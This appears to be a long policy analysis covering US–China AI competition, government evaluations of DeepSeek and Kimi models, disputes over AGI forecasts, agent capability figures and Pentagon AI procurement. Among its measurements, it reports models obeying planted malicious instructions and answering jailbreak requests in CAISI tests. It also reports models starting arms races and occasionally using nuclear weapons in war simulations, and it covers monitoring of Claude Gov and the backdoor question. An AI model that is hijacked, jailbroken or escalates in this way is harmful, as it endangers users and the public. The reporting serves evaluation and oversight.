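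V3 disproved the idea that export controls would keep China away from the frontier altogether. It could not show whether they slowed China down, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Efficiency also doesn't make chips less valuable. DeepSeek had published its techniques, so other companies could adopt them. If a technique lets every chip do ten times as much, a company with 100,000 chips still has ten times the capacity of one with 10,000 once both use it. The lawmakers' conclusion was therefore better supported, although they had no answer to Brookings' point about lost sales. Experts also advised Congress to keep the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*.

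### Corrections from interested companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the same day as the letter. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain from rules that hold DeepSeek back. But Amodei had already argued for stronger controls in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser.

He denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and disclosed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Outsiders can't check that figure, but it is in line with the estimate for Llama. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as writing that DeepSeek had come "close to the performance of U.S. models 7-10 months older".

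Later measurements support his claim about V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 9.8 months behind the first proprietary model to reach its level. SemiAnalysis gives V3 a combined score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1, the model that had frightened investors, only 130 days behind, so an official who remembered only "7-10 months" would have overestimated the American lead.

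Amodei attributed R1 to a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models. He wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more on training. That forecast has held up badly, since Chinese companies have kept releasing models a few months behind the leaders. His main argument for export controls was that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips, so access to chips would matter more as the technology advanced. The argument depends on how much computing power future models need. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

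Nvidia had the opposite interest, because the controls reduced its sales. Its spokesperson praised DeepSeek and said that such models could use computing power that was "fully export control compliant". The H800s in DeepSeek's report fit this description, but Nvidia's statement can't establish how DeepSeek obtained every chip it used. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP accused DeepSeek of subverting the controls and demanded answers from Nvidia (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). If Nvidia was right, compliant chips were enough to build a strong model. That could be a reason to drop the controls as useless, but the committee had already used the same fact to argue for extending them.

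The spokesperson added that running such models "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs". The statement was meant to calm investors, but the reasoning is sound. R1 works through long chains of reasoning, so each answer takes more computing. Lower prices can also raise total use of a resource by attracting more users, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same argument, and he too had a business interest in it. On the day of the crash, Kahn (2025) had already questioned in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* whether DeepSeek was as dangerous to Nvidia as investors assumed.

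### The US government's evaluation, September 2025

Eight months after the panic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, published its own results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

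| Subject | Main finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hacking tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best | The summary doesn't say whether this means percentage points |
| Cost of use | One US model cost 35% less at a similar level | The claim rests on a single US model |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to obey planted malicious instructions | CAISI used a simulated environment |
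| Jailbreaks | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, US models 8% | The figures are for one common technique |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | The summary mentions no similar test for US official narratives |

The hijacking and jailbreak gaps are so large that these cautions hardly weaken the findings, and an agency choosing a model should take those gaps seriously. The cost finding is easier to misread. People argued in January about the cost of training a model, but CAISI measured what users pay to run one. An official who read that DeepSeek lagged in "cost" might have concluded that the government had refuted the $5.6 million training figure, which it had not tested.

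Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The evaluation was independent, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Lutnick promised in the same statement to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". His description of the results therefore warrants strong skepticism, much more than CAISI's measurements do.

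CAISI's next test of a DeepSeek model was better designed. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the US comparison model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. It again compared DeepSeek's model with only one American model, but this finding is easier to believe because it went against the department's earlier message.

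On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. The scores of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, show how both findings could seem true.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
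| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, non-public) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

An official who saw only the first two rows would have thought the models nearly equal. CAISI combined all its results into a rating on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 rated 460 points above V4 Pro, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

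### The gap in late 2026

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka calculates that it reached its level 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Kimi was even closer on another index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 when it came out in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. These figures leave out the companies' private models.

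Open models appear further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or unknowingly train it on leaked answers, so private results are a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

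China is ahead among models that anyone can download. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the leading proprietary models, about three months further behind than China's Kimi.

The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a software flaw it is given. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later, so an official who still relies on the July result may be underestimating what Chinese models can do.

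## Two opposite claims about human-level AI, 2025

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. Less than three months later David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives" about runaway AI had been wrong. Von der Leyen had relied on executives who gain from high expectations, and Sacks read too much into the state of the market just after a disappointing product launch. By late 2026 her forecast had held up better than his main conclusion, although several of his smaller points were correct.

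### The Commission's forecast

Von der Leyen made the remark on 20 May 2025, in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and she wanted the next plan to be more flexible. She complained that the current one fixes 90% of spending in advance, according to a transcript published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. She used AI as an example of how quickly such plans go out of date. When officials negotiated the current budget, she said, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

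Her case for flexibility holds whether the true date is 2026 or 2040, because it is unwise to fix spending seven years ahead if official expectations can move by 24 years within one budget. But the forecast wasn't a slip. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Commission, in its AI Continent Action Plan, also expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI.

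Critics pressed the Commission for the source of the forecast. According to their open letter to von der Leyen, which the Czech article *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, the Commission answered only after "a lengthy process". She had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published the letter on 10 November. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) put the number at more than 200 in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*.

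The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They asked von der Leyen to retract her own statement, check what companies say about their products and seek impartial scientific evidence. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* also mentions the worry that repeating such claims would undermine the Commission's credibility when it regulates AI. The worry is reasonable, since the Commission enforces EU law on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

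Their criticism of the sources was sound. Amodei, Altman and Huang all benefit when governments expect rapid progress, so their three statements were much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The companies didn't agree on a date either. Altman's private forecast to President Trump extended to January 2029, whereas Anthropic still thought in August that someone could build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026. The Commission also had better evidence available in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which came out four months before the speech. Negele and colleagues note that the EU was among the bodies that nominated experts for it.

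The signatories had a weaker case for calling von der Leyen's statement "inaccurate". An executive with a product to sell can still be right, and in November 2025 nobody could know whether a forecast for 2026 would be correct.

Part of the argument was over the word "approach". Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which MLex summarised as a claim that AI would reach it. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her statement as being about superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This weaker claim is easy to defend, but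 few people at the budget conference would have understood "already next year" that way.

Shrishak and Birhane also try to show what hype costs the taxpayer. They cite about €7 million over three years for the Commission's in-house AI tool, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. The cloud figure is weak evidence, because all of that spending came before the speech and organisations buy cloud services for many reasons. The EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years is a better example, because a government that expects AGI soon will build more data centres than one that doesn't. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

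### Sacks on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the launch went badly. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* lists a broken router (the software that chooses which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and changes to the chatbot's personality that users disliked. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things".

Sacks posted his verdict on the state of AI two days later. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* carries the full text. He first described the theory he was rejecting, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves all others behind and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". He then argued that the opposite was happening:

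- The leading models had similar benchmark scores, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different things, such as coding or mathematics.
- Five American companies were competing at the frontier, which helped the United States and prevented a monopoly. Sacks thought the likeliest bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship.
- Open models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost.
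- Many specialised applications would share the profits, so no single superintelligence would capture them all.
- Models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. People had to prompt them heavily and check the output, so predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted near the top. He hedged more than President Trump, who a year later called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Sacks' colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen, who liked GPT-5, agreed with Sacks that it did not support the more extreme scenarios, utopian or destructive.

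Most of Sacks's observations were accurate, but the conclusions he drew from them were weak. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Someone who believed it would have expected several companies to be close together in August 2025, so their closeness was hardly evidence against the scenario. Competition also doesn't remove the danger that a company loses control of its own system. If all five companies train their models in similar ways, the models may all have the same fault.

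The claim about jobs was already in dispute. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cited a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". That category could include a company replacing its payroll software, so the figure showed little about how many layoffs AI caused.

### One launch and a longer trend

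Transformer replied that GPT-5 had been a disappointment mostly because of its name. OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each new number, but GPT-5 was a refinement of OpenAI's existing models. If OpenAI had given the name to o3, a reasoning model it released in April, the headlines might have been better even though the technology was the same. Transformer warned that people like Sacks would get "a false sense of security".

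Negele and colleagues give another reason why GPT-5 looked like a small step. They cite research suggesting that it improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3. But OpenAI released several models in between, so users got most of the improvement gradually. They conclude that officials should judge progress by long-term trends rather than by individual releases. They think AGI will plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier, which is later than von der Leyen's date but much too soon to support Krishnan's conclusion.

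Transformer was referring to the trend in models' time horizons, which GPT-5 followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures these by giving models a large set of tasks and recording how long people take to do the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, but a model released two months after its predecessor needs a horizon only 41% longer to stay on trend, and a user asking for help with an email would probably not notice the difference.

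ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much the results depend on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Those estimates are uncertain because few people attempted some tasks and nobody finished others. A systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the rate of growth stays the same. METR's chart is therefore good evidence on whether progress has slowed, which was the question in August 2025, and weaker evidence on exactly how long a task a model can handle.

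It is even weaker on what a model can do in an office. In the same week as Sacks's post, METR (2025) published a study of AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because its tests, formatting or general quality were poor. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overstate how useful agents are in practice. An official could reasonably have accepted both that progress was fast and that the benchmarks overstated what the models could do.

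### The "fear-mongering" charge

In October 2025 Sacks moved from disputing the forecasts to criticizing the people who made them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay in which he compared AI to a "mysterious creature" and said he was afraid. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

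The clearest case of source discounting in the debate concerns Anthropic's warnings about AI. The strongest argument for discounting them is that Anthropic loses little by giving a warning and can benefit in several ways. A warning advertises the power of the company's models and attracts customers who want a careful supplier. It can also lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a small one can't, or to restrictions on Chinese rivals and open models. A company in this position might warn of danger whether or not the danger was real, and if so, an official can learn nothing from its warning.

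Even if Sacks was right about all of this, an official who discounts the warning should only return to the estimate they held before it. An official who thought there was a 20% chance of serious danger, and then learned that Anthropic would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, should still think 20%. A lower estimate would require evidence about the systems themselves, which Anthropic's motives don't provide.

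The charge about motives also had problems. Anthropic had endorsed California's new AI safety law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September. But the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted them to fall on smaller developers. The law could still have helped Anthropic's reputation, and the company's support for chip export controls does fit its commercial interests. But its warnings turned the president's AI adviser against it, which hurts a company that sells to the government.

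Sacks was not neutral either. He was a longtime technology investor, and his firm, Craft Ventures, had moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI when he became an adviser, according to Lichtenberg. It would be fair to discount his claim in the same way, but doing so would not show whether either side was right.

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen had made much the same argument against Amodei, though their politics were nearly the opposite of Sacks's. They thought Amodei was exaggerating to sell a product, while Sacks thought Amodei's company was exaggerating to get regulation. Finding out how much company leaders exaggerate requires comparing their predictions with what happened.

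### Scoring the forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with actual progress. The forecasts came from company leaders, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that someone would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

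| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
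| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

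The exercise has several weaknesses. Todd had taken part in the debate he was grading, arguing in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Most of his measures are benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to count and have grown especially fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The results are also related, since better models raise all the scores at once, so five underestimates are weaker evidence than they appear. The rule of thumb favors company leaders, because it counts a promise as a good forecast even if keeping it took three times as long as they said.

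A stricter method gives a much worse result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss. Only one of the five predictions settled by August 2026 had come true. The misses included Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence can't establish anyone's accuracy. The ledger's result is compatible with Todd's, because a prediction that comes true four months late counts as a miss in the ledger but as a near-hit for Todd.

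The size of the delay is more useful to an official than the verdict. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable predictions in their own *AI 2027* scenario, the kind of story Sacks had dismissed. In February 2026 they estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They too were assessing their own work, although they reported that progress had been slower than their scenario predicted.

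### What agents could do by late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on the work its researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results, which count only tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
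| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models.

OpenAI sells these agents and estimated the success rates itself, though a company that only wanted to advertise probably wouldn't have published a 75% failure rate. The bigger problem is that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers gave agents only those two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The real effect of the change is unknown, so an official can't conclude from these figures that the agents became twice as good in seven months.

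The figures also show how far real work lags behind the benchmark trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's data with time horizons extrapolated from models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google. By the OpenAI measure, a model expected to complete 33-hour tasks completes only one-hour tasks. Naam's objection applies to anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when superintelligence will arrive. It gives Krishnan's claim little support, because the internal success rates were rising too.

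METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from AI as Normal Technology, likewise describes poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck.

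Von der Leyen's forecast looks fairly good against this record. In 2026 AI did better than nearly all people at reasoning whose results can be checked, such as mathematics. It was still clearly worse at deciding which questions are worth asking. "Approach" is a fair word for that combination, and the Commission did not need to retreat from it. But the Commission did need better evidence than the word of three chief executives, because even when a poor source is right once, officials can't tell when its next forecast will be wrong.

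Sacks has a more mixed record.

| Sacks's claim in August 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading models are close together | Still true, with the best Chinese open model about three months behind in December |
| Predictions of mass job loss are overhyped | Todd finds no large effect on employment so far |
| People must prompt models and check their work | Still largely true, but according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August |
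| Models are not rapidly improving themselves | AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic |

Anthropic's 26% should be treated with caution, because the company relied partly on Claude to rate the work, and "led" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Researchers at OpenAI described a similar change. According to The Rundown AI, when asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said an agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

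Self-improvement matters most, since Sacks had treated its absence as the reason to stop worrying. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), which fits a year's worth of progress into a little over six months. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. This is the process that Sacks said the doomers had got wrong, though it is far from a sudden takeoff in which one model leaves all others behind. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so officials outside the company can't check how strong the case is.

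## Frontier AI contracts at the Pentagon, 2025–2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed to pay four AI companies up to $200 million each. By September 2026 more than two million people had used the department's chatbot platform in a single week. The department checked that the chatbots were secure, but the public evidence on whether they do military work well is mostly user counts and anecdotes.

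### What the department bought

The four companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. CDAO (2025) said the awards would help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", meaning chains of tasks that AI agents carry out largely by themselves. Each agreement has a $200 million ceiling, so the department could spend at most $800 million in total and may spend much less.

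CDAO called the companies leaders in their field but did not mention any test comparing their models on military tasks. xAI was a surprising choice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security* (2025), because its chatbot Grok had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. Part of the awards' stated purpose was to give the department experience with the technology, so a contract is weak evidence that a model has passed a demanding test, though officials elsewhere might assume it has.

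The department already knew at least one of the products. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to about three million troops, civilian employees and contractors. Google Cloud (2025) advertised "industry-leading AI models" and the War Department (2025) promised "a more efficient and battle-ready enterprise", phrases too vague to prove wrong.

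ChatGPT and Grok joined the site on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An OpenAI official told Nextgov that military logisticians could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or to draft transport requirements (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. A logistics office can check the logistics claims by giving the model last month's records and comparing the result with its staff's work.

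### What testing and use have shown

The department spent months on security testing before ChatGPT went live. A former defence official told Nextgov that one agency builds the closed environment where a model runs, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. All three chatbots are cleared for sensitive unclassified information. These checks matter a great deal to a military buyer, but a model can pass all of them and still get a supply figure wrong.

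Since the launch, the department has mainly published figures on how many people use the site. The first large figure appeared in the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave two more in a speech reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Graham (2026) reported the latest in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

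| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | People using AI in the department, according to Michael |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil in its first two months |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", according to Michael |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The growth is real, but it is weak evidence of quality, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily. Training has not kept up. Michael said 50,000 people had signed up for it by June, about one for every 30 users.

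Michael also described staff who load their papers into the system and produce a draft of a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He runs the part of the department responsible for GenAI.mil, so his success stories warrant some skepticism, as a vendor's would, and he gave no measurements. But if the five-hour figure is right, the tool saves time unless staff need more than 195 extra hours to check and correct the draft. The bigger danger is that staff don't check the draft and Congress receives a report with invented facts.

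Early users disagreed about the product. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) draws on interviews with current and former personnel, most of them anonymous, about a week after the launch. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had received, if not the best. An infantry corporal who used it to write standard procedures for his company said it had covered points he hadn't considered. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got acceptable drafts, but they lacked the military's own terminology.

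The most serious complaint, from a defence official, was that Gemini appeared to draw on stored copies of web pages unless the user switched this off. He called this "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Few users would know the setting existed, because nobody had trained them. He also said people were "furious" that the site could do less than NIPRGPT, an older Air Force chatbot the department was retiring. A handful of interviews can't show how common these experiences were, but they suggest what a proper evaluation should measure.

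### What the auditors found

Eight months before CDAO signed the four agreements, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) artificial intelligence services and governance found that CDAO was late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The delays left other parts of the department unsure what CDAO was responsible for. The department responded with a newly approved plan and said it was revising its guidance.

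*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. All of these dated from before the July 2025 awards, so the findings describe the department's general ability to buy AI, not how it handled the four companies that received them.

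Officials at every agency reported trouble writing requirements, testing products before and after purchase, predicting costs and finding technical experts. The Pentagon's best-known example is Maven, which uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The department first funded Maven without clear requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the contracts had never defined them. They are now adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts.

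Prices were also hard to judge, though a bad price is easier to spot than a bad model because the buyer can see the price in the proposal. For a new infantry combat vehicle, the Army received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year just to license AI targeting software. That would have come to more than $500 million a year, and the Army refused.

GAO also found that the department did not require its staff to record what they learned from AI purchases. Officials at all the agencies said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The department accepted a recommendation to start collecting these lessons. The July 2025 awards were "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly exempt from normal federal purchasing rules. These agreements are faster and attract companies that don't usually sell to the government, but GAO has warned that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

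The office that oversees weapons testing has shrunk since Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff had more work than they could handle across 173 weapons programmes, some of it outside their expertise. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The office doesn't test workplace chatbots, so the cuts don't explain the lack of published results from GenAI.mil. The cuts will matter more as AI moves closer to combat. Michael said in June that people still choose the targets but that AI could help decide when to strike them.

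### Why military and diplomatic uses are hard to check

A logistics office can count its mistakes. But suppose a foreign ministry asks a model whether to accept a ceasefire offer and refuses on its advice, and the war continues for a year. Nobody can find out what would have happened if the ministry had accepted, and officials may disagree about whether the aim was to save lives, hold territory or keep an ally happy.

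*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that this makes foreign policy one of the hardest areas in which to evaluate AI. Secrecy makes evaluation harder still, because governments don't want adversaries to know where they use AI or how it fails, and vendors have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet about failures. As a result, outsiders know least about the most consequential uses.

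A review of public research screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven of those used games such as *Diplomacy* as a substitute for real foreign policy. The search could have missed papers whose abstracts didn't mention the subject. Governments may also run secret evaluations, but an official without access to them has very little research to consult.

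One of the other five papers is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. They had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis. They scored each day's actions, giving more points to more violent ones.

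All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Even with no crisis at the start, the average escalation score for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rose from about 10 to 26. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The test had no human players for comparison, and its models are now several generations old, so the results are not reliable evidence about the models the Pentagon uses today. A government could still run the same scenarios on each new model to see whether it is more or less aggressive than earlier ones.

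Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing the work into smaller tasks that experts can mark, such as checking whether a model cites its evidence correctly or identifies an ambiguous clause in a draft agreement. They also want to compare staff working alone, models working alone and the two together. Such tests can show whether a minister had accurate papers when choosing a policy, but not whether the policy was wise.

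### Could Anthropic change Claude after delivery?

The department had also planned to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. It wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. His statement is more credible than a sales claim because it put the company's contract at risk. In February and March 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, and the company sued. The dispute had damaged trust between Anthropic and the government before the government's export order in June.

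The technical issue in court was whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already using. In its original risk assessment, the government assumed that the company had a backdoor into the deployed system. Anthropic gave evidence that it did not. It could not directly see how the department used Claude, and it could enforce its usage rules only through the contract. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

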